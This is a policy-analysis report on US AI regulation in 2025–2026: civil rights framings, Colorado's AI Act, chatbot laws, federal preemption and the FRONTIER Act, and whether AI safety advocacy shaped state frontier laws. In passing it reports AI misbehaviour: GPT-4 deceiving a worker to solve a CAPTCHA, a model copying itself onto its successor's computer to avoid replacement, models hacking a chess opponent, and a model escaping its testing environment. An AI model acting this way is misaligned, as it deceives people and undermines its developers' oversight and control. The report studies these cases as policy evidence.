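The new memo did weaken the framing. Friedler and Selbst found that it gave bias and equity lower priority. The memo also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It removed election protection and many uses in education from the list, such as software that detects cheating or influences admissions.

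Discrimination survived as a concern partly because two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, require OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the first specifically calls for ways to reduce bias. Trump could revoke Biden's order without replacing it, but his officials had to replace the memo.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado went further than any federal text. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It required both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system. Civil rights law already covered much of this for employers, but a general duty on developers was new.

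Colorado's AI Act never took effect. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI sued to block it in April 2026. On May 14, the state repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its results in people's lives. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called Colorado's new law narrower than the old one but still significant for the systems it covers. The law's main tools seem to be disclosure and human review, so a rejected applicant may learn that a program was involved and ask a person to look again. This would help more with a suspected mistake in one case than with a pattern of discrimination, which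 shows up only when somebody compares many decisions.

The replacement was not secure either. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued. The attorney general's office published revised draft rules on October 6 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, still asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, because a promise of restraint does not bind future prosecutors.

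Other states kept pieces of the old agenda:

- Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover discrimination by AI in employment, and AI Law Tracker lists the change as in effect since January 2026.
- Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved, Mills reported.
- California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. The state also has a law on labeling AI-generated content, with a start date of August 2, 2026, in AI Law Tracker's list, which keeps alive one of Biden's remedies for deceptive content.

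Illinois acted the most quietly, and its law is in force. Illinois added AI to a civil rights statute that courts and employers already knew, while Colorado tried to create a new system of duties.

### Chatbots and children

By mid-2026, legislators in both parties agreed on the need to address a present harm from chatbots. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had stepped back from broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. Meanwhile, a mix of Republican-led and Democratic-led states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon) had passed laws that year on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children.

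Many of these laws and bills would require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, give parents some control and keep conversations private. Connecticut's covers companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user. A company may let one interact with anyone under 18 only if it has programmed the chatbot not to encourage self-destructive behavior and given parents tools to manage its use.

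The White House also supported protections for children. When Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, the White House said it would not target those that protect children, and its later policy framework urged Congress to pass its own protections. Congress had already acted on one item from Biden's order by passing the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

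Child safety replaced the older framing politically but kept little of its content. Both concern harm that is already happening, regardless of a model's size. But a law on companion chatbots doesn't help a tenant whom a screening program has wrongly marked as a risk. Such a law protects the chatbot's users, while victims of algorithmic discrimination often never use the system that harms them and may not know it exists. Colorado's attorney general is implementing the state's new chatbot law together with SB 26-189, so one set of draft rules covers both problems.

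### Did extreme risks push present harms aside?

Some researchers who study bias have long argued that attention to catastrophes draws money and political effort away from people whom AI is harming now. The design of the policies gives this argument some support. The new duties that Biden's order imposed on companies were in its part about severe risks, and the AI Safety Institute's published tests did not cover discrimination. The state frontier laws leave discrimination out almost by definition. A hiring program that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not come close to being a catastrophic risk under these laws, because it would cause no deaths, injuries or property damage.

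A legislature that passes a narrow law can still pass another one, though, and Illinois has both kinds. The timing also counts against the argument, because the civil rights framing did best in the months after Biden's order, when official interest in extreme risks was high. OMB's first memo came out in March 2024, and Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205 in May. Friedler and Selbst trace the memo to a decade of work by civil society groups, academics and industry, which led first to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The framing had its own supporters and did not depend on attention left over from the study of weapons.

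The other explanation is that partisan politics separated the two. The evidence for this is strong in Washington. The losses began within days of the change of president, and the officials responsible cited ideology rather than claiming that bias was a lesser problem than bioweapons. The success of child safety also supports this explanation, because it shows that legislators who worried about catastrophes still had time for everyday harms that neither party saw as the other's cause. In Illinois, the frontier bill itself passed with nearly unanimous support.

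Partisanship explains Colorado less well, because Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers when the state passed its law, delayed it and replaced it. The Associated Press reported that governors had stopped several of the broader state measures because they thought them too burdensome for the industry. A rule about bias in any AI system also applies to far more businesses than a rule for developers with over $500 million in revenue. The Chamber of Commerce, which fought Colorado's draft rules, represents more than three million businesses.

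The researchers' complaint may still be right in a weaker form. Biden's drafters had mostly treated severe risks and civil rights separately, which made it easy for later officials to keep severe risks as a concern and discard civil rights. However, NIST at first dropped the words "safety" and "fairness" together.

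## Can the federal government still override the state laws?

Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so. Trump cannot cancel them alone, so he has used lawsuits, funding conditions and pressure on Congress. The leading House bill to override the state laws copies most of their definitions.

### How preemption works

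Federal law can override, or preempt, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal statutes above state ones. Congress can explicitly bar states from regulating something. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal rules cover a subject so fully that states can't add their own. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the power Congress has given the agency.

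An executive order mainly directs federal officials. It can displace a state statute only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models for Trump to carry out. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

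A federal statute that preempts state law can set a ceiling or a floor. Federal airline law sets a ceiling by barring states from regulating fares, while the federal minimum wage is a floor that lets states require more but not less.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt, a provision in the 2025 budget bill, would have blocked state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. For ten years, states could not have enforced most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, though laws that made AI easier to use could stay. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

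The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, the vote mattered a great deal for the severe-risk framings. The moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which the state had not yet passed. It did not distinguish between laws on hiring software and laws on weapons, so it would have blocked both.

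Republicans tried again that November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, and Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December.

### The December 2025 order

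On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and the Department of Commerce to list the "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. States with such laws would lose access to any money from a federal broadband program that was left over after they had paid for building networks.

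According to the Justice Department memo that created it, the task force would argue, among other things, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument doesn't require a federal AI statute, because courts have long read the Constitution itself as limiting how much a state may burden trade between states. The funding threat is legally weaker, since the power to attach conditions to federal grants belongs mainly to Congress.

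In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", preempt state laws that did not fit it, and protect children, intellectual property and free speech. On the security of advanced AI, the Congressional Research Service quotes the framework's advice to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. That wording is too vague for a state legislator to use as the basis for defining a dangerous model.

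The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) joined in on July 1 with a proposed policy statement that said a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and judges need not agree with it. The FTC's argument also fits the frontier laws poorly, because it concerns states that push developers to alter a model's accurate answers, and publishing a safety framework doesn't alter them.

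### The cases in court

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, which the Associated Press missed when it found no sign in June that the administration had gone to court against a state AI law. Other challenges followed the Colorado suit, but the known cases cover different subjects from the frontier laws.

| State law | Subject | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
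| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination by AI in important decisions | xAI, joined by the Justice Department | The state replaced the law before any ruling |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | xAI | A judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | AI that creates fake nude images of people | xAI, with Justice Department support | A judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |
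| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Severe risks from frontier models | No known suit | No known ruling |

In the Colorado case, the federal government attacked the civil rights framing. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused the state of making companies adopt "woke DEI ideology" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The government argued in part that the law's exemption for AI used to increase diversity authorized unequal treatment (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). SB 53 has no such exemption and does not regulate discrimination.

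The Minnesota case is harder to reconcile with the White House's promise to leave alone state laws that protect consumers and children. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported the Justice Department's filing in support of xAI in August. The judge ruled against xAI in September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how a stronger challenge would fare.

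xAI's challenge to California's training-data law is the most relevant case for SB 53, because both laws require developers to publish information they would rather keep private. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that transparency serves "an important governmental interest". The Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal trial judges in California, so a broad ruling for xAI would give any developer a model for challenging SB 53. A ruling for the state would not settle whether SB 53 is valid, since a summary of training data and a report on catastrophic risk raise different questions about trade secrets and public safety.

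The lack of a known suit against the frontier laws is only modest evidence that they are legally secure. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, and a large developer may not want a public fight over a requirement to publish a document it already publishes. Moses expects the task force to target California's laws, and expects federal opposition to binding safety requirements in particular.

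### Bills that copy the state definitions

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws and "preempt" others, such as AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking. But a law about training frontier models specifically regulates development, and according to both the Future of Privacy Forum and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the preemption clause could displace all three "federalized" laws. Federalizing a state law therefore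 means replacing it with a federal version that state attorneys general may help enforce.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

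On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The table shows both texts beside the state laws.

| Subject | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Frontier developer | No revenue test | Revenue above $50 million | No revenue test |
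| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Close to the state test | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Catastrophic risk | 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Similar, but not limited to a single incident | 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
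| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it shows higher catastrophic risk | Absent | Reportable if it shows higher catastrophic risk |

The federal drafters kept the state definitions and widened several of them. California officials had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under SB 53, because nobody was hurt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report for "loss of control of such model" even if nobody was hurt. The June draft had dropped the injury condition weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach did not inspire that change. But Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when she backed the bill, describing a model that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment"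 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

The FRONTIER Act also restores a part of Biden's definition that the states had left out, which covers help for people who direct a cyberattack themselves. The bill adds "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers any help with these weapons "that is not publicly available". It drops the requirement that the help be expert-level.

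The federal bill's spending test would impose heavier duties on some companies than the state laws do. Larkspur, the invented developer with $320 million in annual revenue, has only basic duties under the state laws. If it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, the federal bill would require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and modest AI spending would have lighter duties under the federal bill than under the state laws.

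The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it as algorithms improved. A future administration could therefore narrow the class of covered models without asking Congress, but not widen it.

### Stronger remedies, and what states would give up

The bill goes well beyond disclosure. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an assessment that no state law requires. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

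The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewals would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This process would give the government a clear legal basis for actions like the one it took earlier in 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model, but it would also require the government to meet deadlines, give written reasons and face review by a judge.

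In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that "new" does not exempt laws already in force. The clause would also limit how much of Governor Newsom's November recommendations California could adopt. The state probably could not require outside verification or broader incident reports, though it is less clear that the clause would stop it from ordering a shutdown.

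Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and pointed out that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The act's liability provisions are also weak, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verification organization only for willful misconduct, not for carelessly approving a dangerous model.

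Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers, a government power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters, reported that the negotiators had published no text. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill defined catastrophic risk that narrowly, it could regulate weapons risks more strictly than any state law does and still remove the state provisions on loss of control without replacing them.

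### Company and campaign positions

The large developers disagree more about what states may do before a federal standard exists than about whether there should be one. OpenAI and Google asked the administration for preemption in their March 2025 submissions for the AI Action Plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times that June, and his company endorsed SB 53 in September. Meta started and funded political committees in 2025 to support state candidates who favored lighter AI rules.

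OpenAI's position has since become harder to classify, because in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. A company can want both strict rules and a single rulebook, but the details of its proposals show which it wants more. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one frontier developer's plan for federal legislation and found preemption "specified far more fully than the measurement methods" that would make the safety duties work. The plan covered liability for severe harms in a single principle.

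Rival political committees fought over the same question. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a national framework in place of state rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Two former members of Congress founded the opposing group, Public First, to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026.

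### Bans and pauses

Some politicians and campaigners consider the argument over disclosure too timid. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to the cap proposed in California's November recommendations.

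Sanders and Casar's bill treats a model's capability as the harm, regardless of its safeguards or who uses it. Biden's order and the state laws assume that a developer can test a dangerous model, manage the risk and release it. Sanders and Casar reject that assumption, so if Congress passed their bill, pre-release testing would serve mainly to identify illegal models.

On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit is unlikely to succeed because judges rarely stop an industry from developing a product because of what it might do later.

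### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) acknowledges that AI was seldom the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want done about it. Democrats will write any bill to preempt state AI laws, but Trump can veto it until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) had already argued, while Republicans controlled Congress, that preemption would need support from both parties.

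Trahan moved first by publishing a new outline on November 19. It calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Some comparisons would be easy, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which is stricter than a 15-day one. A court or agency would have to decide harder ones, such as whether Illinois's annual audit of every large developer protects people more than continuous verification of only the largest.

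A return of the 2025 moratorium would do the most damage, because it would forbid state rules without replacing them. It is also the least likely outcome after the midterms. A court ruling could do similar damage, depending on the grounds. If judges found that state frontier laws burden interstate commerce too much, Congress could pass the same rules itself. But if they found that forcing developers to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, Congress would face the same obstacle, and only measures such as confidential reports and government testing might survive.

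The FRONTIER Act would write the severe-risk framings into federal law, in broader terms than the state versions, and would be much harder to repeal than an executive order. If it barred states from setting stricter rules, the framings would depend on one department's willingness to enforce them, though state attorneys general could also sue. They would remain in both federal and state law if the Act set only a minimum standard. Neither version would help the civil rights framing, but the bill would not end that framing in the states, because it preserves generally applicable laws and state rules on how businesses use AI.

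LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect that same month.

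## Would these framings have lasted without AI safety work?

By July 2026, three states had enacted a definition of dangerous AI that dates from 2023, and a bill in Congress repeated most of it. The definition had therefore outlasted the federal order that first contained it. It is harder to show that the people who first promoted the definition caused it to last. Governments feared biological weapons long before anyone worked on AI safety, and officials might have asked AI companies about them anyway.

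AI safety work here means the research, advocacy and grants of people who want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. There are four main explanations for why a framing lasted:

- Inheritance: later drafters copied earlier texts, or the same experts advised on both.
- Rediscovery: officials dropped the framing and returned to it after an alarming event, as they might have done without ever hearing of AI safety.
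- Security interest: the United States has tried for decades to keep weapons of mass destruction and hacking tools from its enemies, and it added AI to an old list of worries.
- Company practice: legislators wrote down what large developers already did. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Those that operate in Europe also had to prepare for the European Union's AI Act.

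More than one of these can be true, since different framings, or different parts of the same one, may have lasted for different reasons.

### What policy research leads one to expect

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of why governments take up a subject. It draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transportation. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams. In the first, problems come to officials' attention, often through a disaster or a new statistic. In the second, specialists develop policies and try them out on each other, sometimes for years. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A proposal has its best chance when the three streams meet. Kingdon called this a policy window, and an advocate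 with a proposal ready can use it before it closes.

Two of Kingdon's arguments matter for AI. The first is that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and more often strengthens a worry that people already had. The second is that asking why an idea caught on when it did is more useful than searching for its origin, because every idea has a predecessor.

California's SB 53 fits this account well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* shows that in April 2025 the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but already had the support of the three advocacy groups that later promoted the full law. Governor Newsom's working group published its report on June 17. On July 1 the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Eight days later Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill and cited both the report and the vote.

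In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why policies stay the same for decades and then change quickly. They called the mix of facts and feelings through which people understand a subject its "policy image". In the 1950s Americans associated nuclear power with progress, and a few friendly institutions controlled it. Critics later drew attention to accidents and waste and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Baumgartner and Jones called this search for a more receptive institution "venue shopping".

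AI safety advocates were already working in the states before the federal reversal made the states more important to them. California debated Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, throughout 2024, and Assemblymember Alex Bores began drafting New York's RAISE Act that August.

Research on policy termination, the deliberate ending of policies and agencies, would also have predicted much of what happened. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later. Peter deLeon argued in 1978 that particular programs are the easiest to end and government functions are the hardest. Trump ended a reporting program with one signature, but the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, and federal testing of AI models continued. The general tendency of agencies to persist, rather than advocacy, may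 explain part of that.

### How process tracing tells explanations apart

Process tracing is a method for studying causes within a single case. For each explanation, the researcher looks for evidence that it predicts and its rivals do not. Evidence that every explanation predicts does little to help choose between them, however much of it there is.

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) names the most useful tests. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing is only weak evidence for it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that day, but so were many other people. Passing a smoking-gun test, such as finding the suspect with the weapon, is strong evidence for an explanation, but failing it doesn't rule the explanation out.

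The strength of a clue is the chance of seeing it if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if a rival is true. In an invented example, a state law might have a 60 percent chance of repeating an odd technical phrase exactly if the state copied earlier texts, and a 1 percent chance if it started afresh. The ratio is 60, so someone who began with even odds should now put the odds of copying at 60 to 1. A mention of biological weapons might be 95 percent likely if the state copied and 90 percent likely if it did not. That ratio is about 1.06, so the mention would barely change the odds.

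| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Exact repetition of arbitrary details; the same people behind several texts | New definitions from people with no link to the old ones |
| Rediscovery | A gap, then a return soon after an event, in a form that fits the event | Laws that name the danger before the event |
| Security interest | Weapons and hacking stay while other dangers drop out; security agencies take charge | Lasting rules about dangers that involve no enemy |
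| Company practice | Laws require what large developers already do and leave out what they don't | Strong opposition from those developers |

### Who wrote and supported the state laws

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. Campaigners have reason to claim credit, but two of the three had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

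Support went well beyond AI safety groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than 50 supporters, including Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute but also labor unions, children's advocates and Anthropic. Some allies in these campaigns had other aims, and a coalition like this can pass a definition that most of its members would not have written. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the earlier bill's advocates, says the actors' union at first seemed mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices.

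*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also had a wide range of contributors, including some two dozen people who reviewed the draft. The reviewers included Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*; Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report; Arvind Narayanan, a critic of much AI safety thinking; and Janet Napolitano, a former Secretary of Homeland Security. Reviewers do not control a text, but the California report takes its survey of risks, which includes loss of control, directly from the International AI Safety Report.

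In New York, Bores had a computer science background and could learn from California's failed bill, SB 1047. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* described an early draft of his RAISE Act as an attempt to revive some of SB 1047's ideas while addressing objections to it. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reported that Bores sent the August 2024 draft to all the major developers, asked them for another round of changes that December, and published the bill the following March. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) listed itself, Encode, Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters.

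Some of these groups' funding is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on extreme risks, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000 for Encode, $383,000 for the Secure AI Project and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but nothing for Economic Security California Action. All three recommendations were for general support, so they do not show that Tallinn funded work on a particular bill, and the fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants.

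Coefficient Giving, a larger funder, argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that more donors would help build a stronger coalition for AI safety. This shows that it wanted such a coalition, but not that it paid the sponsors of these laws. Two contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53 have since joined Coefficient Giving.

### Evidence for inheritance in the states

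The compute threshold is the strongest evidence, though not proof, that the states borrowed an earlier framing instead of arriving at it independently. They repeated Biden's phrase about 10^26 operations word for word, and nothing in the technology makes that number the natural threshold. California's drafters also knew of an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from the EU's AI Act, and it quoted a passage on the European threshold of 10^25. Lobbying could explain why the drafters preferred the higher number, since fewer models reach it, but not why they repeated the rest of the phrase.

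The casualty threshold in New York's law is a similar clue. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The amended law lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, the same as California's. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". Bores's long drafting process therefore had less effect on the final definition than Wiener's did.

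The clause on loss of control is better evidence that AI safety work mattered, because the other explanations account for it poorly. Federal security officials had mostly stopped mentioning the danger, and the laws came before the breaches of summer 2026 were known. The Assembly committee justified the clause with experiments. In one, GPT-4 told a human worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In others, a model due for replacement copied itself onto its successor's computer, and models losing at chess hacked their opponent to make it forfeit. AI safety researchers and the developers' testers produced most of this evidence. Tallinn's fund recommended $1.13 million for Palisade Research, which ran the chess experiment.

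SB 53's choice of dangers also suggests, though more weakly, that it inherited its framing from AI safety work. Bommasani and colleagues found "clear and established evidence" of harm from scams, bias and privacy violations, while they called the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. SB 53 covers the less certain risks, although a legislature guided only by the strength of the evidence might have started with the established harms. But the less certain risks could kill far more people, and older laws already dealt with fraud and privacy.

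A framing needs more than texts and advocates to last. The discrimination framing had both, and the federal government still abandoned it. Kingdon noted that a proposal survives among specialists only if it is workable and fits the values of people in power. Under Trump, concern about bias did not fit those values.

### Events and security agencies in Washington

Inheritance explains less of the federal record. Trump's order on model testing came soon after Mythos and measures only hacking, which suggests that Mythos prompted it. A definition copied from Biden's would probably have kept biological weapons.

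The NSA's leading role in carrying out the order points to security interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a national security memorandum three days later directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help industry secure its data centers and advanced AI. Security interest also explains the quiet months of 2025 better than the other explanations do, because weapons and hacking stayed on federal lists when no alarming event had put them there, while loss of control dropped off.

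However, a general interest in security does not explain the choice of remedy. The Congressional Research Service compared the order's AI models to technologies such as lasers, which come under export controls that mainly limit who may buy a product. The practice of asking companies for access to AI models before release came from the voluntary promises of 2023 and the AI Safety Institute's agreements. Kingdon's theory may explain how these causes combined, since Mythos gave officials an urgent problem and they already had a way to respond.

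### Company practice as a rival cause

Anthropic made the best case for this explanation when it endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the company wrote that the bill "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. The drafting history fits this explanation, because legislators kept the published safety frameworks, which many large developers already had, and removed the compulsory outside audits, which would have been new.

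But Anthropic also warned that without a law, developers might face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs as competition increased. A voluntary practice that companies may soon give up cannot by itself make a framing last. Some industry groups also treated the bill as more than harmless paperwork. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others opposed it unless legislators amended it. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors complained that large technology firms had spent millions of dollars on lobbying.

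European rules are a stronger alternative explanation for why the loss-of-control framing lasted, because they also cover that danger. Developers that operate in Europe would have had to address it in writing even if no American state had acted. The RAISE Act's sponsors used the European rules to argue that their own bill was feasible (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). Both houses had already passed the bill by then, so the argument could influence the governor's decision but not the legislature's.

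However, company practice and the European rules are not independent of AI safety work, because both come largely from the same small community working through other institutions. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code of practice for these models, and Anderljung and Bommasani vice-chaired others.

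### Would a law have come anyway?

The most serious objection to giving AI safety advocates credit is that California might well have written a law without their work to draw on, and there is good evidence for this. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called transparency from frontier developers "one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it", as quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

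Public opinion also gave legislators a modest reason to act. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

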